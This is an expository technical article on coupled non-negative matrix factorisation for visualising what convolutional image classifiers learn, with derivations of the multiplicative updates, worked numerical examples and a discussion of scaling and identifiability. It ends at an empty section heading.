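# Multi-aspect matrix factorisation for visualising the internal representations of convolutional networks

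## Background: activations as matrices and what it means to factorise them

Multi-aspect matrix factorisation is a method for examining what a convolutional neural network, a common kind of image classifier, has learned. The analyst runs a set of images through a trained network, records how strongly the units in several layers respond, and approximates these records with a small number of shared patterns. Each pattern has a weight for every image, recorded unit and pixel, so the analyst can find the images with the highest weights for that pattern and look for what they have in common. Uday Singh Saini and Evangelos Papalexakis of the University of California, Riverside, developed the method between 2018 and 2022. Its name comes from their 2022 paper *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*.

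Given a trained classifier and a set of unlabelled images, we want to know which images the network treats as alike and which parts of the network respond to them. An accuracy score cannot tell us this, because calculating it requires labels and it measures only the final answer. For example, a network might identify ships correctly because it has learned to recognise hulls or blue water. Saini and Papalexakis (2018), in *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, asked how a set of test images interacts with each layer, and whether the network's behaviour on those images is enough to characterise it.

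Many other methods relate human concepts to a network's activations, and Schwalbe (2022) reviewed more than thirty of them in *Concept Embedding Analysis*. Some are supervised, meaning that the analyst supplies labelled examples of a concept, such as stripes, and looks for that concept in the activations. Others, including multi-aspect factorisation, find groupings in the activations and leave people to name them afterwards. Nobody has to guess in advance which concepts matter, but a grouping may have no good name, or a person may name it too readily.

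### From an image to a column of numbers

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the input values beneath them and adds the products to get one number. Applying one filter at every position produces a grid of numbers called a channel. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so wherever the edge lies. Panagakis, Kossaifi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Tensor Methods in Computer Vision and Deep Learning* that this sharing also greatly reduces the number of trainable weights.

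Two operations usually accompany the convolution. Max-pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest number in each small block. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Each resulting number is an activation, and a neuron here means one channel at one position. The next layer takes these channels as input, so deeper neurons depend on larger patches of the image and on combinations of simpler patterns.

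The small network in the 2018 paper takes greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Its first convolutional layer has 10 filters of 5 by 5 weights, its second has 20, and pooling and a ReLU follow each. Assuming the common settings (no padding at the borders, pooling over two-by-two blocks), the first layer produces 10 grids of 12 by 12 after pooling, or 1,440 neurons, and the second produces 20 grids of 4 by 4, or 320 neurons.

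To represent a layer's activations as a matrix, the analyst first lists all its activations for one image in a fixed order, as a single column. Doing the same for $N$ images and placing the columns side by side gives a matrix $A_j$ for layer $j$, with one row per neuron and one column per image. The analyst arranges pixels in the same way. A 28 by 28 grey image becomes a column of 784 brightness values, while a colour image becomes three columns, one in each of the separate matrices for red, green and blue. Column $k$ represents the same image in all these matrices, and the coupled factorisation relies on that correspondence.

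Panagakis and colleagues note that flattening discards the spatial arrangement of the data. Two neurons of the same channel at neighbouring positions become separate rows, and the matrix does not record that they share a filter or sit side by side. The same flower can therefore produce rather different columns depending on whether it is on the left or right of the frame.

### Low-rank approximation, with and without minus signs

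Suppose four neurons respond to four images: a tulip, a rose, the open sea, and a rose photographed against the sea. With invented numbers, the activation matrix might be

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0&1\\4&4&0&2\\0&0&3&3\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The right-hand side is a factorisation with two factors. The tall matrix has a row for each neuron, the wide matrix has a column for each image, and their product is exactly $A$. Real activations never equal the product of such small matrices exactly, so a low-rank approximation has some error, but it needs fewer numbers. For the 1,440 neurons above and 6,000 images, the full matrix holds 8.64 million numbers, while an approximation with 50 factors holds 372,000.

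The standard tool for this is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes a matrix as a sum of pieces, each made of a direction over the neurons, a direction over the images and a singular value for its size. The neuron directions are at right angles to one another, as are the image directions, and the pieces are ordered by size. Keeping the $d$ largest pieces gives the smallest squared error of any approximation with $d$ factors. The matrix above has singular values 6.85, 4.26, 0 and 0, so one factor leaves a root mean square error (RMSE) of about 1.06 per entry and two leave no error. The singular values therefore quickly indicate how many separate patterns a layer's responses contain.

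The individual pieces are harder to interpret. The two directions over the neurons are $(0.43, 0.87, 0.24, 0.08)$ and $(-0.11, -0.23, 0.92, 0.31)$. The larger piece mixes the flower neurons with the sea neurons, and the smaller one is roughly "sea minus flowers". For the picture of the open sea, the larger piece adds 0.70 to the second neuron, which did not respond to the sea at all, and the smaller piece subtracts 0.70. The pieces sum to the correct activations, but neither direction corresponds to anything recognisable in a photograph.

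Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) avoids the subtraction by approximating a non-negative matrix $V$ by a product $WH$ in which no entry of $W$ or $H$ is negative. The factorisation displayed above is an example. One factor groups the first two neurons with the flower pictures, and the other groups the last two neurons with the sea pictures. The picture of the rose against the sea has a weight of 1 on both. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so NMF can be applied to them directly.

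According to Lee and Seung (2001), principal components analysis (the SVD applied to data with the average removed) generates variety by letting large terms cancel, whereas non-negative factors combine sparsely and only by addition. In the classic example, which uses 2,429 small face photographs, NMF with 49 factors gives pieces resembling noses and mouths, while principal components analysis gives what look like distorted whole faces.

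NMF's factors are easier to read, but for a given number of factors its error is never lower than the SVD's. The factors have no natural order, and adding one more can change the rest. The usual algorithms start from random numbers and improve them step by step, so two runs may produce different results. Banning negative numbers also does not guarantee recognisable parts. NMF's success with faces may not carry over to objects seen from very different angles or with many moving limbs, both of which are common in collections of natural photographs.

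### Aspects and co-clusters

An aspect is one of the kinds of object that the factorisation describes together: pixels, the neurons of a layer, or images. Ordinary clustering groups one kind at a time, whereas a co-cluster combines a group of images, the neurons that fire for those images, and the pixels that tend to be bright in them. In the toy example, the tulip, the rose and the first two neurons form a co-cluster of two aspects, and a matrix of pixel values would add the third.

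Co-clusters can overlap, because images belong to them by weight, and one image can belong to several, as the rose against the sea does. Saini and Papalexakis define a concept as such a co-cluster, but it is better to distinguish the factor from the concept. The factor is a set of weights that the fitting procedure produces. The concept, such as "flowers", is a person's interpretation of those weights after looking at the top images, and it is not used in the fit.

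### Comparing two sets of similarities

It is often useful to ask whether two layers, or two runs of a factorisation, relate the same images to one another in the same way. Comparing them number by number will not work, because layers differ in size and factors come in no fixed order. Similarities between images avoid the problem. In the toy matrix, multiplying the tulip's column by the rose's entry by entry and summing gives 20, while the tulip and the open sea give 0. All such pairs together form an $N$ by $N$ table, $K$, whatever the number of neurons. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two such tables, $K$ and $L$:

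$$
\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde K)\,\operatorname{tr}(\tilde L\tilde L)}},\qquad \tilde K=HKH,\quad \tilde L=HLH,\quad H=I-\tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}.
$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, and multiplying by $H$ on both sides removes the row and column averages. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and doubling every activation in one layer leaves it unchanged.

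Simon Kornblith and colleagues brought CKA to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), its main attraction was that it could match corresponding layers of networks that differed only in their random initial weights, which several earlier measures failed to do.

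However, when the similarities are plain products like those above, a few dominant directions can produce a high score, because CKA weights each direction over the images by its squared singular value. *A Case Study of Low Ranked Self-Expressive Structures in Neural Network Representations* (Saini, Shiao and colleagues, 2025) found that this version responded much less to the removal of minor directions than an alternative that weights the retained directions about equally. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) kept the centred tables but measured the distance between them instead of the angle.

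### The image collections

Most of the experiments use three small public datasets. One of them, MNIST, contains 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes. Its standard release has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, although the 2018 workshop paper reports 6,000 test images.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 images for each, of which 10,000 are for testing. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Its "truck" class covers only big trucks, and neither "truck" nor "automobile" includes pickups. Pickup trucks have their own class in CIFAR-100, so probing a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 tests it on a kind of vehicle that its training classes exclude.

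CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 600 images each, and its makers sorted the classes into 20 superclasses of five. Tulips, roses and poppies are in the flowers superclass, for example, and bridges and castles are in large man-made outdoor things. A network trained on the 100 classes never receives the superclass labels, so they provide an independent but imperfect check on whether a factor groups related images. Sharks are classed as fish and dolphins as aquatic mammals, yet photographs of both are largely blue water. A factor that groups them together does not match the superclasses but may still describe the network correctly.

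### The work since 2018 and the evidence on it

Saini and Papalexakis presented the idea at a workshop of the data-mining conference KDD in 2018, as a proof of concept on the small digit network. In *Characterizing & Exploring Deep CNN Representations Using Factorization*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop later that year, Saini and Papalexakis (2018) added that they expected a network's activations to need more factors the more complex the relationship it has learned. Their preprint *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks* (Saini and Papalexakis, 2020) extended the work to CIFAR-100 and to ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer network. The 2022 paper, for the data-science conference DSAA, kept the same core model, gave it its present name and showed its pictures alongside those of established explanation methods.

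By then the group had already begun using subspace clustering as well. Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, rebuilt each image's activations from a weighted combination of other images' activations, and treated images that help to rebuild one another as related. The 2025 case study used a version of this method that takes the weights directly from an SVD. Subspace clustering suits comparisons between layers and between networks, but it gives no weights for pixels or neurons, so it cannot produce the pictures that motivated the earlier work.

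Researchers can check in several ways whether factors describe a network well. The most common is to inspect the top images, neurons and pixels of each factor. This can show that a factor looks coherent to a person, but similar photographs would group together to some extent without any network. A stricter check is to train a network badly on purpose, with too little data or with whole classes missing, and see whether the factorisation reveals the known fault. Neither check shows that the network relies on a factor to reach its answer. Showing that requires a faithfulness test, in which researchers alter or remove the factor inside the network and measure the change in the output. Studies with people test whether factors are useful, since a factor that affects the network's output may still mean nothing to the person reading it. Case studies of particular classes are the closest to practical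 use. They can reveal a specific confusion that nobody had suspected, but a few successes are little evidence of how many confusions the method would miss.

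## How the coupled factorisation works

The factorisation starts from the flattened matrices introduced above. Each layer $j$ has a matrix $A_j$ with its $a_j$ neurons as rows, and each colour channel $i$ (numbered from 0) has a pixel matrix $D_i$ with its $S_i$ pixels as rows. All the matrices have the same $N$ images as columns. The analyst can leave layers out.

The analyst also chooses the number of factors, $d$. Saini and Papalexakis then fit all the matrices together by minimising

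$$
\mathcal L=\sum_{i}\|D_i-P_iF\|_F^2+\sum_{j}\|A_j-O_jF\|_F^2+\lambda_P\sum_i\|P_i\|_F^2+\lambda_O\sum_j\|O_j\|_F^2+\lambda_F\|F\|_F^2
$$

over matrices $P_i$, $O_j$ and $F$ with no negative entries. The expression $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. (Its subscript stands for Frobenius and has nothing to do with the matrix $F$.) The first two sums are the reconstruction error, and the remaining terms are penalties that discourage large weights. In their first version, from 2018, Saini and Papalexakis had no penalties and wrote $F$ the other way round, with images as rows.

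The factorisations are coupled because they share a single $F$, so each image has the same $d$ weights in every layer and in the pixels. If every layer had its own $F$, the problem would split into separate factorisations, and the third factor of one layer would have no relation to the third factor of another.

Stacking all the $D_i$ and $A_j$ vertically gives one tall matrix $X$, and stacking the $P_i$ and $O_j$ in the same order gives $W$. Squared errors add up over rows, so the first two sums equal $\|X-WF\|_F^2$. The coupled factorisation is therefore ordinary NMF of $X$, and theorems about ordinary NMF apply to it. Saini and Papalexakis (2018), in *Characterizing & Exploring Deep CNN Representations Using Factorization*, also mention similar preliminary results with PARAFAC2, a tensor model that lets one axis vary in length.

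### Reading the factor matrices

| Matrix | Size | One row | One column |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P_i$ | $S_i\times d$ | a pixel's weight on every factor | a factor's picture in colour channel $i$ |
| $O_j$ | $a_j\times d$ | a neuron's weight on every factor | a factor's pattern over layer $j$ |
| $F$ | $d\times N$ | a factor's weight on every image | an image's mixture of factors |

To examine factor $r$, the analyst sorts row $r$ of $F$ to find the factor's top images and reshapes column $r$ of $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$ into a small colour picture. Column $r$ of $O_j$ shows which neurons in layer $j$ are associated with those images.

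The column shown as a factor's colour picture contains only the brightness that the factor contributes on top of the others, so a sky common to several factors may appear faintly in each or strongly in just one. Saini and Papalexakis describe the picture as an average pattern of pixels for the factor's images, which is roughly right when few factors overlap.

### Deriving the updates

No formula gives the best $P_i$, $O_j$ and $F$ directly, so the algorithm improves them in turn. Take $F$ first and hold the rest fixed. Define

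$$
B=\sum_iP_i^{\top}D_i+\sum_jO_j^{\top}A_j,\qquad M=\sum_iP_i^{\top}P_i+\sum_jO_j^{\top}O_j .
$$

$B$ measures how well each image matches each factor, and $M$ how much the factors overlap. The gradient of the objective is then $2(MF+\lambda_FF-B)$. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this from $F$, which can make entries negative. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, instead give each entry its own step size. Applied to the coupled objective, their choice is

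$$
\eta_{rk}=\frac{F_{rk}}{2(MF+\lambda_FF)_{rk}} .
$$

When we substitute this step, the subtraction turns into a multiplication:

$$
F_{rk}-F_{rk}\,\frac{(MF+\lambda_FF-B)_{rk}}{(MF+\lambda_FF)_{rk}}
=F_{rk}\,\frac{B_{rk}}{(MF+\lambda_FF)_{rk}} .
$$

The same steps for the other matrices complete the algorithm. With $*$ and the fraction bar acting entry by entry,

$$
F\leftarrow F*\frac{B}{MF+\lambda_FF},\qquad
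P_i\leftarrow P_i*\frac{D_iF^{\top}}{P_iFF^{\top}+\lambda_PP_i},\qquad
O_j\leftarrow O_j*\frac{A_jF^{\top}}{O_jFF^{\top}+\lambda_OO_j}.
$$

Every quantity in the fractions is non-negative, so no weight can change sign. A weight grows when the current model gives the image too little of that weight's factor, and shrinks when it gives too much. If the fit is exact and there are no penalties, every fraction equals 1 and nothing changes.

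These steps are not small, so it is not obvious that they reduce the error. Lee and Seung prove that they never increase it. For one image with current weights $f$, the error is a quadratic function whose curvature is the matrix $M$. They replace $M$ with a diagonal matrix $K$ with entries $K_{rr}=(Mf)_r/f_r$, which gives a second quadratic that touches the first at $f$. If the weights move by $f_rv_r$, the second exceeds the first by

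$$
\tfrac12\sum_{r,s}M_{rs}f_rf_s(v_r-v_s)^2\ \ge 0 .
$$

The second quadratic therefore never lies below the true error. The multiplicative update moves exactly to the quadratic's minimum, so the true error cannot increase. *Lee and Seung (2000)’s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Cho, 2025) is a longer guide to these proofs.

Even though the error never rises, the updates can stall at a poor solution. Lin, in *On the Convergence of Multiplicative Update Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, points out that a weight of exactly zero stays at zero even when raising it would reduce the error, and that the denominators can be zero. Zero denominators arise easily with networks, because a corner pixel that is black in every digit, or a neuron that never fires, gives a row of zeros. One update sets the matching row of $P_i$ or $O_j$ to zero, and the next divides zero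 by zero. Saini and Papalexakis add a small constant to each denominator and start from random values between 0 and 1.

Lin's own remedy also raises a weight from zero when the gradient shows that it should grow. He proves that any limit of this modified algorithm is a stationary point, meaning that no small change gives a first-order improvement. After 50 seconds on a set of small face images, the modified algorithm's error was only slightly higher than the original's, at 918 compared with 907.

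### A worked example

Take two pixels, two neurons and three images, with

$$
D=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad
A=\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad
P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad
O=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad
F=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

and no penalties. The starting $F$ treats all three images alike, and the total squared error is 14: 4 from the pixels and 10 from the neurons. The numerator and denominator of the first update are

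$$
B=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}8&4&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10&5&0\\0&2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad
MF=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}F=\begin{pmatrix}5&5&5\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Dividing entry by entry gives

$$
F=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Now $PF=D$ and $OF=A$, so the error is zero after one update. Image 1 belongs only to the first factor, image 3 only to the second, and image 2 has a weight of 1 on each. A method that assigned each image to only one cluster could not describe image 2 correctly.

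The example converges quickly because no pixel or neuron belongs to both factors, which makes $M$ diagonal. The starting $F$ then cancels out, so any positive start gives the same answer. Real factors overlap, so the algorithm needs many iterations. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, ran 5,000 to get 49 recognisable face parts from 13,232 photographs.

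With a penalty of $\lambda_F=1$, the denominators become 6 and 3, and the first update gives image 1 a weight of 1.67 and image 3 a weight of 1.33, instead of 2 for both. The penalty reduces the second factor more because its columns in $P$ and $O$ are shorter overall.

### Settings and computing cost

For their main experiment, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, Saini and Papalexakis used 20 factors with $\lambda_P=\lambda_O=0.0001$ and $\lambda_F=1$. Rescaling offsets most of the effect of the large $\lambda_F$, because multiplying a row of $F$ by $s$ and dividing the matching columns of $P_i$ and $O_j$ by $s$ leaves the fit unchanged. If the row has length $f$ and the matching columns, stacked into one, have length $w$, the best choice of $s$ reduces the penalty on that factor to $2fw\sqrt{\lambda_F\lambda_P}$ when $\lambda_P=\lambda_O$. At these settings the penalty is $0.02fw$. Making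 $\lambda_F$ a thousand times smaller would reduce it only about 32-fold.

Analysing three layers with 3,000 images took less than 15 minutes, excluding network training. Most of the computation in each iteration is for two products per matrix, such as $O_j^{\top}A_j$ and $A_jF^{\top}$, which each take about $a_jNd$ multiplications. Lin gives the same estimate for ordinary NMF and advises computing $FF^{\top}$ first, because the other order builds an unnecessary full-sized reconstruction. The appendix of the 2022 paper gives an operation count for the $P_i$ and $O_j$ updates that does not depend on the number of images. This must be a mistake, since $A_jF^{\top}$ uses every entry of $A_j$.

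An early stage of the usual ResNet-18 for 32 by 32 images produces 64 channels of 32 by 32 values, or 65,536 neurons. With 3,000 images and 20 factors, each large product takes about 3.9 billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do quickly. The activations fill about 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes per value. Memory probably becomes a problem before time does. A first layer with 64 channels of 224 by 224 values, as in some well-known networks for larger photographs, would fill about 39 gigabytes for 3,000 images.

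### Variants

Some layers produce negative activations, for instance when no ReLU follows them. A product of non-negative matrices cannot reproduce negative numbers, and Saini and Papalexakis suggest semi-NMF for such networks. In semi-NMF, the objective for the layer is

$$
\min_{O_j,\;F\ge0}\ \|A_j-O_jF\|_F^2 ,
$$

with no sign constraint on $O_j$. Given $F$, and without a penalty, the best $O_j$ is the ordinary least-squares solution $A_jF^{\top}(FF^{\top})^{-1}$. The update for $F$ needs more care because $B$ and $M$ may now have negative entries. The usual rule separates each into its positive part and the size of its negative part, so that $B=B^+-B^-$, and uses

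$$
F\leftarrow F*\sqrt{\frac{B^++M^-F}{B^-+M^+F}} .
$$

Images are still sums of factors, but one factor can now cancel another's effect on a neuron, which brings back some of the difficulty of interpreting an SVD.

The other two variants aim to make images of different kinds use different factors, so that one concept does not end up spread thinly over many. Write $E$ for the reconstruction error, the first two sums of the original objective. The group-sparsity version minimises

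$$
E+\lambda_F\|F\|_{1,2},\qquad \sum_kF_{rk}=1\ \text{ for every factor } r .
$$

Saini and Papalexakis do not define the norm in the paper, and leave its update rule to their released code. In its usual form, the analyst divides the images into groups $g$ and takes

$$
\|F\|_{1,2}=\sum_g\sum_r\Big(\sum_{k\in g}F_{rk}^2\Big)^{1/2}.
$$

Suppose a group contains two images with weights 3 and 4. If both weights are on the same factor, the penalty is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. If they are on different factors, it is $3+4=7$, so the penalty favours keeping the group together. The condition that each row of $F$ sums to 1 prevents the penalty from being reduced by shrinking $F$ and enlarging $O_j$. In 2020, Saini and Papalexakis fitted this version to the activations alone, without the pixels. They recommend it when the number of groups is known, but if the groups are class labels, the method is no longer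 fully unsupervised.

When no grouping is available, Saini and Papalexakis use total variation together with a soft form of orthogonality, and minimise

$$
E+\lambda_1\|F\|_{TV}+\lambda_2\operatorname{tr}(F^{\top}SF),\qquad S=\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}-I,
$$

with the same condition on the rows. The last term is easier to understand when written out. It equals $\sum_k\sum_{r\ne s}F_{rk}F_{sk}$, which is zero only if every image uses at most one factor. In the worked example, images 1 and 3 contribute nothing and image 2 contributes 2. (The paper gives $S$ as an $N$ by $N$ matrix, but the product is only possible if it is $d$ by $d$.) A large $\lambda_2$ therefore pushes the method back towards ordinary clustering, and makes it worse at describing pictures that contain two things.

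Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring entries of $F$. Penalising such differences makes a photograph smoother, since its neighbouring entries are neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring columns of $F$ are images next to each other in a list. If the list is in random order, it is hard to see why their weights should be similar. If the analyst has sorted the images by class, the penalty uses the labels indirectly. The update also adds to the numerator a smoothing term that can be negative, so the proof that the error never rises does not apply to this update.

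### How much each matrix counts

The remaining objections are deductions from the formulas, not findings by Saini and Papalexakis.

The objective gives every matrix the same coefficient, so a matrix with more rows or larger entries tends to have more influence because it has more squared error to remove. In the digit network, the first layer has 57% of the rows, the pixels 31% and the second layer 13%. If typical values were the same size throughout, the second layer would count for about an eighth of the total, although it is the closest of the three to the network's output. In the usual ResNet-18, the early stage described above has eight times as many neurons as the last stage.

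The scale of the activations matters even more, because it can be arbitrary. In a plain network such as the digit classifier, multiplying all the weights and biases of one convolutional layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 doesn't change the network's answers. The ReLU and pooling preserve the factor of 10, and the next layer cancels it. But every entry of $A_j$ becomes ten times larger, and its squared error counts a hundred times as much.

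Suppose that, for one image and one factor, the pixels alone would give a weight of 3 and the neurons alone a weight of 1. If the factor's column has length 1 in $P$ and length 2 in $O$, and no other factor overlaps with it, the fitted weight is $(1\cdot3+4\cdot1)/5=1.4$. After the rescaling, the length in $O$ is 20 and the weight is $(3+400)/401\approx1.005$, so the pixels now have almost no effect on it.

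A simple correction is to divide each matrix by the square root of its sum of squares before the fit. Each term then measures the fraction of that matrix left unexplained, and the rescaled network gives the same factors as the original. Giving every matrix equal weight is still a choice. Colour photographs have three pixel matrices that largely resemble one another, so overall brightness would count almost three times. An analyst interested mainly in the last layers might reasonably give the pixels much less weight.

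### Unit-length columns

Saini and Papalexakis sometimes rescale every column of every $P_i$ and $O_j$ to length 1 after each round of updates. Their 2020 paper includes this as a constraint, and the 2022 paper makes it optional. In ordinary NMF this rescaling is harmless because, as Lin notes, scaling the other matrix inversely leaves the product unchanged.

The coupled version does not have that freedom, because all layers share one row of $F$ for each factor. If a factor's column has length 3 in one layer and length 1 in another, scaling both to length 1 without changing the products would require multiplying the row by 3 for the first layer and by 1 for the second. The contribution of factor $r$ to layer $j$ is the product of column $r$ of $O_j$ and row $r$ of $F$. Its energy, or sum of squares, is the squared length of the column times the squared length of the row. When every column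 has length 1, the energy depends only on the row, so each factor must contribute the same energy to every layer and to every colour channel.

In the worked example, $O$ would become the identity. The best $F$ for the new $P$ and $O$ would be the average of $D$ and $A$, and the squared error would rise from 0 to 2.5 on the same data. The restriction is worse for real networks than this example suggests, because we would expect a factor such as "flowers" to be weak in an early layer and strong in a late one. The restriction also rules out a strongly coloured factor that is bright in red and dark in blue.

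Rescaling the whole stacked column of $W$ to length 1 would fix the arbitrary scale just as well, with $F$ absorbing the change, and would keep the relative strength of each factor in each layer. Dividing the matrices by their overall size beforehand does not help, because it cannot give one factor different strengths in different layers.

### The same feature in two places

Suppose one filter detects a petal, and there are only two positions. Image 1 has the petal on the left and image 2 has it on the right. The flattened activations are

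$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},
$$

which has rank 2, so an exact fit needs two factors. Summing over positions gives the single row $(1,1)$, and one factor is enough. With $p$ positions, one feature may need $p$ factors. The number of factors needed for a given error therefore depends on how much objects move around the frame as well as on how many kinds of thing the network distinguishes.

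The problem should be smaller for MNIST, where the digits are roughly centred, and for deep layers with only a few positions. It remains in the pixel matrices, however deep the layers being studied are.

### When the factors are unique

In general, the data do not uniquely determine the factors in a factorisation, although an analyst who names a factor "flowers" assumes that they do. Fu and colleagues note that for any invertible matrix $Q$, the pair $WQ$ and $Q^{-1}F$ has the same product as $W$ and $F$. Non-negativity rules out most choices of $Q$. Reordering and rescaling the factors always remain possible, but neither affects the interpretation.

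It does not always rule out enough. Take

$$
P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\quad
F=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
P'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4\\0.5&0.95\end{pmatrix},\quad
F'=\begin{pmatrix}2&1.1&0.2\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}.
$$

To get $P'$, we subtract a tenth of the first column from the second. To get $F'$, we add a tenth of the second row to the first. Both products equal

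$$
\begin{pmatrix}2&1.5&1\\1&1.5&2\end{pmatrix},
$$

so no measure of error can tell them apart. Yet image 3 has nothing to do with the first factor in one version and a small weight on it in the other. We can continue until we have subtracted half of the first column, at which point image 3 has half as much of the first factor as image 1 does.

Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, use the same subtraction to prove a general condition. If one column of $W$ is non-zero everywhere that another is, we can subtract a little of the second from the first, so the factorisation is not unique. The same holds for the rows of $F$. For two factors, and an exact fit that needs both, they show that the factorisation is unique exactly when each factor has a pixel or neuron that the other lacks, and an image that the other lacks. The worked example meets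 this condition because its first pixel and image 1 belong only to the first factor, and its second pixel and image 3 belong only to the second.

Coupling helps here because the subtraction has to work in every $P_i$ and $O_j$ at once. A single neuron in any layer that responds to one factor but not the other can therefore prevent it.

With more factors, no equally simple rule is known, but the factorisation is unique if $F$ and $W$ are both separable. $F$ is separable if every factor has at least one image that contains that factor alone, and $W$ is separable if every factor has a pixel or neuron of its own. The idea comes from satellite imaging. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), researchers in that field called it the pure-pixel assumption, meaning that for every material on the ground,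 some pixel shows only that material.

Few sets of photographs would satisfy this, and a weaker condition is enough. Consider three factors, and rescale each image's weights to sum to 1. Every image is then a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure factors. Separability requires an image at each corner. The *sufficiently scattered* condition requires only that the region spanned by the images contain the circle inscribed in the triangle, along with a technical condition that rules out borderline cases. For $d$ factors, the weight vectors of the images must span a cone that contains

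$$
\{x\ge0:\ x_1+\dots+x_d\ \ge\ \sqrt{d-1}\,\|x\|\} .
$$

The inscribed circle touches every side of the triangle, so some images must lack the first factor, some the second and some the third, but no image has to consist of a single factor. If $F$ and $W$ both satisfy the condition, the factorisation is unique.

It is unclear whether activations satisfy this requirement. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), usually only one of the two NMF matrices has enough zeros, and imaging is one of the applications where this causes problems. Pixels are unlikely to meet the requirement because almost any pixel is somewhat bright in almost any kind of photograph. Neurons behind a ReLU are more promising because many of them output zero for most images. Adding layers should also help because it makes the matrix taller. *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random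 Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020) shows that a taller matrix is more likely to satisfy both conditions if its entries come from a continuous random distribution. But neighbouring neurons often respond almost identically, so ten thousand extra rows may help much less than the same number of independent rows would.

Gillis and Rajkó note that testing the sufficiently scattered condition is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method works in every case. The theorems also assume an exact fit, but 20 factors do not fit a ResNet's activations exactly. Even if the best solution is unique, others with slightly larger errors may look quite different.

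Fu and colleagues compare two methods for finding five topics in 1,683 news articles. The method with a uniqueness guarantee separates a White House scandal, a car workers' strike, a space shuttle mission, a basketball final and a school shooting. The method without a known guarantee spreads words about the scandal over several topics. A factorisation of activations could blend "flowers" and "fruit" in the same way, and the top images would still look fairly coherent.

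Adding a penalty that encourages zeros to the objective would make the factors better determined. So would minimum-volume NMF, which favours, among good fits, the one whose factors enclose the data most tightly. Semi-NMF makes them less well determined because it removes the constraint on $O_j$, so uniqueness depends more on $F$. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives the first necessary and sufficient condition for semi-NMF to be unique. Tensor models are often unique under milder conditions, and *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) shows that non-negativity can extend those guarantees.

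### What restarts and initialisation can do

Non-uniqueness is easy to confuse with a separate problem, which is that the algorithm may not reach the lowest possible error. Lee and Seung point out that the error is convex in $W$ alone and in $F$ alone, but not in both together. A run can therefore end in a local minimum, where no small change to $W$ and $F$ reduces the error even though a lower error is possible elsewhere. Restarting from different random values and keeping the run with the lowest error works reasonably well, and is practical at 15 minutes a run.

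Restarts can reveal different solutions with equal errors, but give no basis for choosing between them. If several runs reach nearly the same error with different factors, the data do not determine those factors and the analyst should not name them. A factor's appearance in every run is evidence for it, but not proof, because similar starting values may lead the algorithm to similar solutions out of many possible ones. Gillis and Rajkó also prove conditions under which one factor's column is unique even when the others are not, and provide a program to check these conditions. This would suit an analyst who interprets factors one at a time, if it can be made to work with inexact fits.

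The comparison has to match the factors themselves, for example by pairing those whose columns of $W$ point in the most similar directions. Saini and Papalexakis instead tested stability by running the factorisation with $\lambda_F$ set to 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and comparing the image similarities $F^{\top}F$ using CKA. All the scores were 0.95 or 0.96, so the relations between images barely changed. But CKA can miss a change in the factors. It is exactly 1 for $F$ and $F'$ in the non-unique example above, because their similarity tables differ only in scale after centring. Varying $\lambda_F$ also matters less than its range suggests, for the reason given earlier.

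Initialising the factors deliberately, for example from an SVD, makes runs repeatable and often faster, but it does not make the solution unique. Fixing the random seed doesn't either, and it keeps the analyst from seeing the other solutions. Multiplicative updates can never change a starting value of exactly zero. An analyst can use this to keep a factor out of a layer, but an initialisation method that produces many zeros will impose the same restriction unnoticed.

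## What inspecting the factors shows

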